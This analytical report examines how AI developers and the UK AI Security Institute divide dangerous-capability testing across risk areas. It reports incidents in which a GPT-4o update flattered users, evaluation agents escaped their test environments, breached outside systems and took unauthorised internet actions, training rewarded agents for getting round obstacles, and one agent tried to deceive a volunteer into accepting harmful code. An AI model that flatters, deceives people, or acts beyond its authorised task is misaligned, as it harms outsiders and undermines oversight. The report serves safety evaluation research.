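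OpenAI and Google may agree more about the danger of persuasion than their decisions suggest. Persuasion usually works slowly and leaves time to respond, so it fits poorly with OpenAI's requirement that harm be immediate or irreversible. Google also notes that harm from manipulation would develop more slowly and that society can defend itself. It treats this as a reason to avoid costly security measures, but still tests for the ability. Google calls its manipulation level exploratory and warns that the level may change substantially.

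Google's approach is better at detecting changes in how persuasive models are. Investigations into misuse can uncover an influence campaign that is already running, but they can't show before release that the next model is much more persuasive than the last. OpenAI's approach frees specialists to work on areas where harm could come faster. Whether that justifies weaker detection depends on how good the manipulation tests are, and Google itself says research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage.

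### The EU's common list

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, limits how far companies' lists can differ. It is voluntary, but signing it is a way for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act, and all three companies have signed. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
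- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

Four of the five risk contracts in the European Commission's 2025 tender match this list.

Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond the Code's fixed list. They list possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, then decide which are systemic, considering what they know about the model and past incidents. The Code requires adequate staff, time and computing power for evaluation, but it doesn't set a share for each risk. A company could spend fifty times as much on cyber risks as on manipulation and still comply, provided it could defend both assessments.

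Under the Code, OpenAI again has to assess manipulation, and Anthropic has to assess cyber risk, for which its own policy has no threshold. Both companies keep legal requirements in separate documents. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the Code and a Californian law, but the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. Anthropic has its own compliance framework. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode criticises this framework as a weaker companion to the main policy, with no binding rules on how the company uses models internally. If a company's staff treat the legal document as paperwork, they may assess a risk that appears only there less thoroughly than one with a threshold in the main framework.

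### What the companies report about each risk

The system cards or safety reports that companies publish with their major models show which methods a company used in each area. The structure of Google's 217-page *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) makes the differences between areas easy to see.

| Area | Length | Evidence with its own heading | Google's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | About 12 pages | Threat modelling, threshold assessments, fixed question sets, outside testing, a check for deliberate underperformance | May be approaching the critical level for biological information |
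| Cyber | About 7 pages | Threat models, threshold assessment, elicitation, outside testing | May be approaching the critical level |
| Manipulation | About 15 pages | Threat models, threshold assessment, elicitation, outside testing | Not among the levels flagged in the summary |
| Loss of control, including AI research | About 27 pages | Threshold assessments, a review of research automation inside Google, a broad review of loss-of-control risk | May be approaching the tracked level for stealth; no significant overall acceleration of AI research |

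Manipulation gets about twice as many pages as cyber, although Google flagged cyber as a danger and did not flag manipulation. Page counts are a weak sign of how much effort Google puts into each risk overall, for the same reasons as counts of AISI's publications. A new kind of test also needs more explanation than an established one. These counts also leave out the next part of the report, eight pages on safeguards against misuse, which has headings for cyber and weapons but none for manipulation.

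A long report can also leave readers unable to judge the tests. The blogger thezvi writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that many scores were impossible to interpret, and that comparisons switched between two older models so that the new one always came out ahead. He also sees all three companies moving towards holistic assessments, in which staff run many tests and then form an overall judgement. He thinks this works only if the company has a strong safety culture.

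Anthropic considers its threshold for AI research met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI probably doubles the pace of progress. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, it would instead grow about 81-fold. No set of test questions can measure that speedup, so the company has to study its own output. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version of the threshold then in force, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective.

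In November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had stated that this model probably did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the system card covers a single model, while the announcement concerns the direction of the company's research. Anthropic reduced its detection lag by acting on a forecast. Google, which also uses evidence from its own laboratories, had reported in October that AI was automating some parts of its research but that people remained involved.

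Methods differ more between risk areas than between companies. For biology and cyber, companies use specialised tests and outside examiners. OpenAI added its own evaluations for Astra, and AISI later tested the model on its hardest network. For AI research, companies take measurements of the company itself. Nuclear and radiological weapons get the least visible attention. OpenAI has left them in a research category, Anthropic has no threshold for them, and Google's report includes them in a chapter whose flagged finding concerns biology.

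### What public benchmarks cover

Many outsiders rely on public benchmarks because they can't inspect most of these tests. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) measured how well those benchmarks match the risks that European regulators care about. They used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from widely used benchmarks according to the EU's list of dangerous capabilities and tendencies, after checking that the model's judgements were reliable.

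On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions in a benchmark concerned a model's tendency to make things up, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. The remaining 7% or so covered everything else on the list. Prandi and colleagues found no questions about evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development, the capabilities most closely connected with loss of control.

Companies have a good reply to part of this, because popular benchmarks are mostly used to compare how useful models are, and no company relies on them alone to make decisions about dangerous capabilities. Google uses tests built around its own threat scenarios, and AISI has its own tasks on self-replication. Such abilities are also easier to detect when an agent works on a real computer than when a model answers questions, so a count of questions was likely to find little. The study's percentages describe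 the coverage of popular public tests in 2025, not how companies divide their effort.

The gap still matters for anyone without access to the private tests. A university group or a small regulator can learn a great deal about made-up facts from the standard benchmarks, but it has to trust the company's own account of whether a model can escape control. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* makes a similar point about Anthropic's new risk reports, which it describes as valuable for transparency but still largely dependent on self-reporting. Outside review helps only if the reviewers can see the tests, and Anthropic requires a full review only when a report both covers a model past the AI research threshold and omits information that outsiders would need to judge the risk.

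## Have serious AI problems appeared where little testing was being done?

If giving each risk area a fixed share of testing leaves dangerous gaps, serious problems should appear mostly in areas that evaluators had tested little. Five recent cases offer a rough check. In April 2025 an update to ChatGPT made it flatter its users. Around January 2026 people used Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real people. In the summer of 2026 AI agents being tested at OpenAI, and separately at AISI, took unauthorised actions against outsiders. The fifth case does not fit the prediction, because AI hacking ability jumped during 2026 after evaluators had tested it heavily for years.

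| Case | Testing beforehand | Problem appeared | Tests or controls added | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery in ChatGPT | Extensive, but no release test for flattery | 24–25 April 2025 | Flattery tests under way by 2 May; emotional reliance tests by October | One week; over five months |
| Images made with Grok | Unclear | Around January 2026 | Unclear | Unknown |
| OpenAI's agents | Heavy testing of hacking skill | First signs in late May 2026, breach in July | New tests of whether agents stay within their task, September | About three months from the first signs |
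| AISI's agents | Heavy testing of hacking skill, without live monitoring | 25–28 July 2026 | Live monitoring and tighter internet controls, by 1 October | About nine weeks |
| Hacking ability | Tests since 2023 | April 2026 | Already in place | None |

### Flattery in ChatGPT

A sycophantic model tries to please its user at the expense of honest or sensible answers. An April 2025 update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

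None of the release tests specifically tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI had tested the update a good deal. The company ran question sets on mathematics, coding and chat, and safety tests that focused mostly on misuse by malicious users. Specialists spent time talking to the model, and a small number of ordinary users tried it. OpenAI had people researching emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

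OpenAI's early view was that the update had gone wrong partly because the company had started to train the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The trial with ordinary users was a poor safeguard against this because it also relied on whether users liked the model, so a model that had learned to flatter people would do well in the trial too.

OpenAI was adding sycophancy tests within a week, but tests for the more serious harm took longer. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that more than 170 mental health experts had worked with the company on how ChatGPT should respond to people in distress.

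OpenAI scored models from 0 to 1 by how often they avoided answers that break its rules. In the first results from two new tests, the 15 August version of ChatGPT's default model scored only 0.51 on emotional reliance and 0.27 on mental health. On older tests, it scored 0.65 for threatening harassment and 0.93 for extremism. The version that replaced it on 3 October scored 0.98 on emotional reliance and 0.93 on mental health. So for seven weeks, months after the April episode, people were using a model with a serious weakness that OpenAI's standard tests did not cover.

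This case gives the most direct evidence that a lack of tests can hide a problem, but the comparison with older categories is loose. OpenAI built the new tests around a weakness it already knew about, so low first scores were likely, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use.

### Images made with Grok

In early January 2026, users of the social network X got Grok to turn ordinary photographs of women, and sometimes children, into sexualised images. xAI first limited image generation to paying users, then blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes.

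Few official evaluators were looking at this kind of harm. AISI lists child sexual abuse material only as an emerging area, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have no capability threshold for sexual images. But it is hard to blame the case on a lack of testing. xAI needed tighter limits on its product more than another evaluation, because it had offered a "spicy" mode for making sexual material since August 2025 and almost certainly knew what the tool could produce.

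### Agents that went beyond their tests

The incidents of summer 2026 began inside cyber evaluations. While trying to complete a hacking test, OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and into computers belonging to Hugging Face and others. Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype, and the prototype did most of it. OpenAI (2026) says it never intended to release the prototype. Companies do much of their safety testing when deciding whether to release a model, and testing at that point offers little protection against harm a model causes while still in the laboratory.

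According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. The staff on call investigated the alert and decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI's later investigation found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round obstacles in unintended ways, which could have made the behaviour more common.

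OpenAI reported a new suite of alignment evaluations when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September. The evaluations covered how well a model respects security boundaries and stays within its authorised task, and Astra did better on them than GPT-5.6 Sol. The timing suggests that OpenAI was responding to the breach, but it may have started building the tests before then.

AISI's case is smaller and better documented. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 attempts by seven models at a hacking exercise in late July. In ten of them, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to deceive a volunteer into accepting harmful code for a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI's security staff noticed odd network traffic on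 28 July and shut everything down within an hour, but they were relying on general monitoring, and nobody had set up monitoring for the evaluation itself.

AISI had given the agents internet access because a human attacker would have it. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Of the five cases, this is the closest to what critics of fixed shares worry about, which is that a decision that was sensible at first stays in force after the models change. But this decision was about precautions, not about how to divide the budget among risks.

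AISI was also testing for the danger of agents escaping control, but its self-replication tasks measure what an agent can do when asked. In July, AISI learned by accident what the agents would do to finish a different task.

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents that summer. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that people were lumping together different failures. OpenAI's agents found a way out, Anthropic and Meta had connected tests to the internet by mistake, and AISI had done so deliberately. In Martin's view, the organisations had all failed to monitor the tests. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research defended AISI's experiment as reasonable practice, but agreed that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start.

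The organisations then quickly reassigned staff. Anthropic paused outside cyber testing of its unreleased models for several weeks and put about 150 product engineers onto security work, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and assigned several teams to making them safer. By 1 October it could resume most of its work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A drawback was that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its strongest hacking model so far, while AISI's riskiest cyber tests were on hold.

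### Hacking ability, where tests were ready

AISI has tested AI models' hacking ability since 2023, first by questioning chatbots, then with puzzles, and later with simulated networks. This gave it a long record to compare new models with. In December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced that models' success rate on apprentice-level tasks had risen from under 9% in 2023 to about 50%, and that a model had completed an expert-level task for the first time.

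The jump came four months later. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Because AISI counts the steps each model completes, it could see models getting closer before any of them finished, which a pass-or-fail result would not have shown.

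| Results published | Range | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
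| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

In April AISI also warned that networks without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models. No model had then finished Cooling Tower, AISI's second range. By May a later version of Mythos Preview had finished it too. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) points out that an update to an existing model can matter as much as a new release. An organisation that plans its testing around launch dates could miss the effect of such an update.

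AISI responded by building harder ranges. The Astra models solved one of these, Zero Energy, the first time AISI used it, The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* (2026) reports. Engadget quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." AISI had been raising its forecasts all year, but progress still exceeded them, according to the Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* (2026).

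Some of the December jump may be due to how the test was set up and run. Help Net Security reports that a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, and that AISI had to turn off one of the protections built into Windows. The network was also small and used no cloud services, unlike most real ones. These limitations make it hard to say how a real company would have fared. They matter less for comparing models, since GPT-5.6 Sol never got through.

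OpenAI's own tests gave the first warning about GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability. In one test, on a set of 20 serious software flaws, Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol and also found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. OpenAI limited the model's release because of its hacking ability, as Fortune (2026) reported on 1 September. AISI published its Zero Energy results three months later, so they supported OpenAI's rating but could not have shaped the launch.

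The December results were more useful to defenders. On the day AISI published them, the NCSC told British organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and to fix known flaws within hours instead of days. The NCSC also expects openly available models to match Astra during 2027. Astra launched in September, so if those models are four months behind, they could match it as early as January. Defenders who waited for the December announcement may have only a month or two to prepare, less time than AISI needed to build the range.

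Because AISI had spent steadily for years, it could recognise a jump in capabilities at once and show how large it was, but that spending did not keep its tests ahead of the models.

### What these cases can't show

The first table does not show that neglect causes problems, because it includes only cases where something went wrong. Suppose evaluators follow 20 risks, testing five heavily and 15 lightly, and one risk in five goes wrong regardless of testing. Three problems will then appear in lightly tested areas and one in a heavily tested area. Someone who collected only those four problems would find that three-quarters came from lightly tested areas, even though light testing did not cause them.

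To avoid this mistake, researchers would also have to count the risks that caused no serious problems, and know how much testing effort each risk had received beforehand. Outsiders can't do this without spending figures for each area. Successes are also hard to see, because nobody can list the attacks that the limits on Astra may have prevented.

Heavy testing can also produce incidents. AISI's agents had the chance to misbehave because AISI ran them 122 times with tools and an open internet connection. A biology team that asks a chatbot a fixed set of questions will never have an incident like that, however dangerous the model is. AISI's current check of its past evaluations for similar behaviour is a partial remedy because it includes runs that raised no alarm at the time.

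Hindsight also affects how people describe gaps in testing. OpenAI tested GPT-4o's behaviour extensively but had no release test for sycophancy, so people can describe the sycophancy problem as a failure in either a heavily tested area or an untested one. After almost any failure, someone can define the problem narrowly enough that no test for it existed. A fair check of whether failures occur where little testing was done would need a list of categories drawn up beforehand.

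Even where a gap in testing was real, a larger share of the budget might not have closed it if managers were free to overrule the extra warnings. Before the GPT-4o update went out, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed this against good test scores and positive feedback from trial users, released the update, and later called that the wrong decision. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* likewise presents the release as premature. OpenAI has since promised to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the only evidence is expert judgement.

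Still, the lack of a sycophancy test probably made the bad decision easier. The testers' worry was vague, and some were thinking more about tone and style than flattery. They had no score to compare with the figures from the user trial. A simple test might have given them one, and it would not have needed a large budget, since OpenAI had the new tests under way within a week of the rollback.

A lack of money does not seem to have been the main problem in the agent incidents either. OpenAI had an alert and chose to continue. AISI had not foreseen that an agent would target real people to finish an exercise, and doubling the budget for autonomous systems would not necessarily have helped anyone foresee it.

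Emotional reliance is the area where too little effort most likely delayed testing. OpenAI already had people researching the subject in April 2025, but still took more than five months to make such tests standard. If it had reserved a small share of its testing effort for that work a year earlier, the tests might have been ready before the update they were needed for.

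## What would the best division of effort look like?

An extra month of testing for biological risks leaves one month less for cyber or manipulation. The best division of effort is one that moving time from one area to another would not improve. Search theory, the study of how to divide limited effort among places where something may be hidden, provides a way to calculate this division. It grew out of the US Navy's hunt for submarines in the Second World War.

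### Equal marginal value

Suppose a risk area contains a danger, and each small amount of testing has the same chance of finding it as long as it hasn't been found already. After x units of effort, the chance that testing has found it is 1 − exp(−a·x), where exp is the exponential function and a measures how well the tests work. With a = 0.3, one unit finds the danger 26% of the time. A second unit adds only 19 percentage points, because it helps only when the first unit missed the danger.

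Let w be the value of finding the danger. The expected value of the effort is then w·(1 − exp(−a·x)). Its marginal value, the expected benefit of one more unit, is w·a·exp(−a·x), which falls as x grows. If marginal value is higher in cyber than in biology, moving effort from biology to cyber raises the total expected value until the two marginal values are equal. The total is therefore greatest when marginal value is the same in every area that receives effort. An area receives no effort if its first unit would be worth less than this shared marginal value.

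For three areas with a = 0.3, dangers worth 8, 4 and 2, and 10 units of effort to divide, the best split is about 5.6, 3.3 and 1.0 units. It yields 9.6 of a possible 14, and at that point a little more effort would add the same value in any area. An equal split yields 8.8, which is only 8% less even though it ignores a fourfold difference in what the dangers are worth, because testers would still find something with the extra units spent on the area worth 2.

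An equal split loses more when the dangers differ more in size. With three dangers worth 100, 10 and 1, an equal split yields 73% of what the best split yields, and the best split puts no effort into the third area.

### Why effort should not simply follow risk

A natural alternative is to give each area effort in proportion to its risk. ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, advises this for efforts to reduce risk, according to Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In the example it would mean 5.7, 2.9 and 1.4 units, which yields 99.7% of the best. But that close match depends on the size of the budget:

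| Total effort | Best split | Best yield (of 14) | Equal split, % of best | Proportional split, % of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 2.0, 0, 0 | 3.6 | 70% | 86% |
| 5 units | 3.7, 1.3, 0 | 6.7 | 83% | 96% |
| 10 units | 5.6, 3.3, 1.0 | 9.6 | 92% | 99.7% |
| 30 units | 12.3, 10.0, 7.7 | 13.4 | 99% | 98% |

An organisation with a small budget should put all its effort into the largest danger, and the third area should get some only once the budget passes about 6.9 units. With a large budget the best split is much more even, because there is little left to find in the first area. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) found a similar effect of budget size in recorded tests of an airline-booking agent. With 50 trials, an even spread found 25% of the impact-weighted failures that a perfectly informed tester could have found, while a method that weighted scenarios by impact and learned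 as it went found 86%. The gap shrank as the budget grew.

Dividing effort in proportion to risk also ignores how well the tests work. Suppose the area worth 8 has poor tests, with a = 0.05 instead of 0.3. It still accounts for 57% of the total risk, but its best share of the 10 units drops from 5.6 to 3.7. The best division can therefore give a larger risk less effort than a smaller one if testing for the larger risk reveals little.

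Real tests can differ enormously in this way. If a harmful behaviour appears in one run in a hundred, about 300 independent runs have a 95% chance of showing it. If it appears in one run in a million, the same chance requires about three million runs. For one run to be equally valuable in both cases, finding the rarer behaviour would have to be worth 10,000 times as much. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared eight sets of tests with a calculated limit on what such evidence can establish. The test sets were adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

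This is a reason to test catastrophic risks differently, more than a reason to neglect them. Specialists can deliberately provoke a rare behaviour, which raises *a*. Kaur adds that a high success rate for attacks does not by itself make a test informative. The test must also produce different results for dangerous and safe models.

The exponential curve is an assumption. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, judged it fairly realistic for many military searches but clearly unsuitable for others. The curve suits repeated attempts with a working test. AISI's cyber scores instead rose by a roughly constant amount with each doubling of the token cap. If the value of testing follows that pattern, its marginal value is inversely proportional to effort, and the best division gives each area effort in proportion to its risk multiplied by its gain per doubling.

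Laboratory trials fit neither curve, because half a trial may yield no usable result. Suppose the smallest area in the example needs 2 units to build a test before testing can find anything. Building the test and dividing the other 8 units yields 8.6, while leaving the area out and dividing all 10 units between the other two yields 9.5. Giving the area the 1.0 unit from the original formula would be a waste, because that isn't enough to build the test. A test that lasts for several years may still be worth building, since it wouldn't have to be rebuilt each year.

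The hardest quantity to estimate may be w. It depends on how likely the danger is, how much harm it could do, and how much of that harm somebody would prevent after learning about it. For example, xAI would probably have learned little from another test of Grok's image tool, however serious the harm. And if a company has already tested an area thoroughly, a government institute that repeats the work will find less with each extra unit of effort. The best division for one evaluator therefore depends on what the others are doing and whether they share their results.

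### When the aim is to measure a rate

Sometimes an evaluator wants to know how often a model fails across many kinds of request, which is a sampling problem. The statistician Jerzy Neyman gave the classic solution in 1934. According to *TS-Neyman* (2026), the best sample size for each group is proportional to N·S, where N is the size of the group and S is its standard deviation, a measure of how much results vary within it. If each test in a group costs c, the evaluator also divides that group's N·S by the square root of c.

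The error variance that a group contributes to the overall average is proportional to N²·S²/n, where N is the group's size, S is the standard deviation of results within it, and n is its sample size. One more test reduces this by about N²·S²/n². The best division makes the reduction per pound equal across groups, so n is proportional to N·S/√c, where c is the cost of one test.

Suppose 90% of requests to a chatbot are ordinary and it mishandles 1% of them, while 10% are hostile and it mishandles half. If tests were divided in the same proportions as requests, 10% would go to hostile ones. Under Neyman's rule, the share is 36%, because results vary much more for hostile requests, and the overall failure rate can be estimated just as precisely with 43% fewer tests. If each hostile test costs four times as much as an ordinary one, the hostile share falls to 22% of the tests but uses just over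 half the budget.

Gains in practice have been smaller. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) grouped test questions by the uncertainty of another model's answers. Its approximate version of Neyman's rule cut the average squared error by about 16% compared with plain random sampling. Equal and proportional splits among the same groups each cut it by about 9%.

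However, nobody knows S before testing. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) proposes running every question a few times, estimating how much the results vary, and using Neyman's rule to divide the remaining runs. If the first round is too small, chance can make a group look far more variable than it is. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) describes earlier work that found such errors can leave the evaluator worse off than an even split would.

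Neyman's rule is useful within a risk area, for instance when a team wants a single refusal rate across many kinds of dangerous question. Teams can also use it to decide when to stop testing. After GPT-6.2 Astra's unbroken run of successes on Zero Energy, one more attempt would probably add little to the estimate of its success rate.

The rule is much less useful for dividing a budget between cyber and biology, because an average of the two failure rates would mean very little and the rule doesn't account for how much worse one failure might be than another. An evaluator looking for a single catastrophic ability needs the search rule instead.

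### When an attacker chooses the route

The analysis so far treats the danger like a lost object, which stays put during the search. But criminals and hostile states can choose among routes of attack. If they can tell which weaknesses remain, the loss depends on the best route still open to them.

In the three-area example, the remaining risk in each area is its weight times the chance that testing has missed the danger, assuming that somebody fixes whatever testing finds. The best split leaves a risk of about 1.5 in every area, so an attacker gains nothing by switching areas. An equal split leaves 2.9, 1.5 and 0.7. The equal split raises the loss by only 8% if danger arises at random, but doubles it if an attacker chooses the area with the most remaining risk.

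The search rule and this levelling rule give the same split when the tests work equally well everywhere, but different splits when some tests are poor. With a = 0.05 in the area worth 8, the search rule gives that area 3.7 of the 10 units. Levelling gives it all 10, and even then it remains the most attractive target. An evaluator facing random danger shifts effort towards areas where it works well, but those gains are useless against an attacker who still has a better target elsewhere.

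The operations researchers Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) found a similar contrast in the defence of physical sites. In *Nature plays with dice*, they assumed that each unit of defence at a site reduces the damage by a constant amount. They found that a defender facing random events should concentrate on the sites where a unit achieves most, while a defender facing an adversary should spread resources to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites. Neither policy matched the common practice of proportional shares.

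*Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) starts with independent sites, where levelling is the natural policy, and then adds complications. Two of them resemble problems in AI testing. First, some spending, such as on border defence or intelligence, protects every site at once, much as AISI's shared work on getting the best performance from models helps all its risk areas. Second, some threats can arise from either strategy or chance, like a disease that could come from terrorists or from nature. Hacking ability is similar, since a criminal may choose to use it and an agent may use it unprompted, as OpenAI's did in the Hugging Face breach.

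Attackers may also want different things from what the defender expects. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) explains a model that Bier developed with Santiago Oliveros and Larry Samuelson and published in full in 2007. The attacker sees the defences and picks the target with the highest expected payoff. The defender has only a probability distribution over what the attacker values, and so often hedges by spreading money across several targets. If two targets receive money, marginal losses and marginal costs must again balance.

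In this model, it can be best to leave a minor target undefended. A minor target can even be too secure, if strong defences there push attackers towards something more valuable. When there are very many similar targets, each is so unlikely to be attacked that defending any of them costs more than it saves, and money should go only to the few that stand out. Defenders who act separately spend too much in total, because part of each one's spending just shifts risk to a neighbour. AI companies may face a version of this problem if blocking misuse of one company's AI sends criminals to another's.

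Bier contrasts these results with US counter-terrorism grants after 2001. Congress guaranteed each state 0.75% of one programme's funds, which divided about 40% of the money without regard to size or risk. Another programme was meant for the highest-risk cities, but its list grew from seven to 80 within about a year. Guaranteeing every listed risk area a minimum share of AI testing could dilute the effort in the same way if the list keeps growing. The comparison is imperfect, however, because testing an area rated low-risk also provides information about whether that rating was right.

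### Do attackers really switch?

The best-known evidence comes from *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993), which used quarterly data for 1968 to 1988 to estimate how international terrorists changed their methods after new security measures. Metal detectors in airports reduced hijackings, but other kinds of hostage-taking and assassinations increased. Fortified embassies faced fewer attacks in which terrorists barricaded themselves in with hostages, but assassinations rose after this change too.

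CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime-prevention methods, summarises a later review of five studies of airport security. Tighter security was associated with about 6 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds per period, with no significant change in the combined number. Tighter security may still have reduced harm, because a hijacked airliner may put far more people at risk than a kidnapping. Four of the five studies used data from the same two decades, so the five results are not independent. In its summary of counter-terrorism research, Public Safety Canada found almost no high-quality evaluations.

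There is better evidence that attackers switch between similar attacks than that they switch to unrelated ones. Enders found that terrorists replaced hijackings roughly one for one with other logistically complex operations, such as kidnapping, according to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*. By the same reasoning, a gang that can no longer get help with ransomware might turn to fraud or to an openly available model, but would have little reason to turn to a pathogen. Levelling probably matters more within a risk area, and between models, than between areas as different as cyber and biology.

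Unlike a physical defence such as a metal detector, which blocks a gun, an evaluation leaves the model as capable as before. An attack route becomes less attractive only when somebody acts on the result, as OpenAI did when it limited the release of GPT-6 Astra. A calculation that treats testing as defence therefore overstates its value where the developer is unlikely to act or no good safeguard exists.

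Publicity also works differently in AI testing. In Bier's model, the defender prefers to make its defences public because this can steer attackers away from valuable targets. A published test result may instead show attackers a weakness that nobody has fixed. *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (Powell, 2007) studies a related dilemma, in which extra spending on a weak site protects it but can also reveal that it is weak. Attackers rarely see how an evaluator divides its budget, though they can learn a lot by trying the models themselves.

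Some risks, such as flattery in ChatGPT, involve no attacker choosing the weakest point in OpenAI's testing. The search rule is the better guide for these risks, so an organisation that covers both misuse and accidents cannot apply levelling to its whole budget.

### Where could the weights come from?

Both rules need weights, and historical frequencies are of little use for harms that have never happened. Two recent surveys asked experts instead.

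In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) came closer to asking about marginal value. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 researchers, about a tenth of those invited, rated areas they knew from a list of 105 in technical research on AI reliability and security. They scored importance from 1 to 5 by whether solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in losses). They scored tractability by whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The survey ranked areas by multiplying their average scores for importance and tractability.

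| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Product | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.2 | 3 |
| Evaluations of deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.2 | 4 |
| Cyber evaluations | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.1 | 4 |
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.1 | 4 |

Three kinds of dangerous-capability evaluation were among the top five areas, so these experts thought more money for testing would be well spent. The order among the three means little. If one of the three people who rated weapons evaluations had scored the importance of those evaluations one point lower, they would have ranked below cyber evaluations. Multiplying scores also assumes that a 4 means twice as much as a 2, and nobody asked the experts whether they used the scale that way.

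Coverage was also uneven. The survey dropped 29 areas that had fewer than three ratings on either question. These areas included everything under privacy and fairness, as well as evaluations of automated AI research, for which Anthropic and Google have thresholds.

Agreement varied greatly by subject. For work on detecting hidden capabilities, which 16 people rated, the average variance of the scores was 0.29, meaning that scores typically fell about half a point from the mean. For building verifiable and robust AI systems, it was 2.80, or about 1.7 points from the mean on a scale four points wide. The five areas of strongest agreement all involved evaluation, monitoring, detection, or the security of multi-agent systems.

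The low tractability of access control shows why importance alone is a poor basis for dividing effort. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* also reports, from a separate ranking exercise, that many of the most important priorities were among the hardest to carry out. The most cost-effective ones were shared foundations such as assessment protocols and incident response.

The larger survey, by Saeri and colleagues, was led from MIT and the University of Queensland. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. From September to November 2025, 272 experts took part in up to three rounds, and 214 completed all three. For each of 24 risks they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophic, meant harm such as more than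 a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

If organisations took no new measures, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. These were the five with the highest expected severity:

| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophic harm | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
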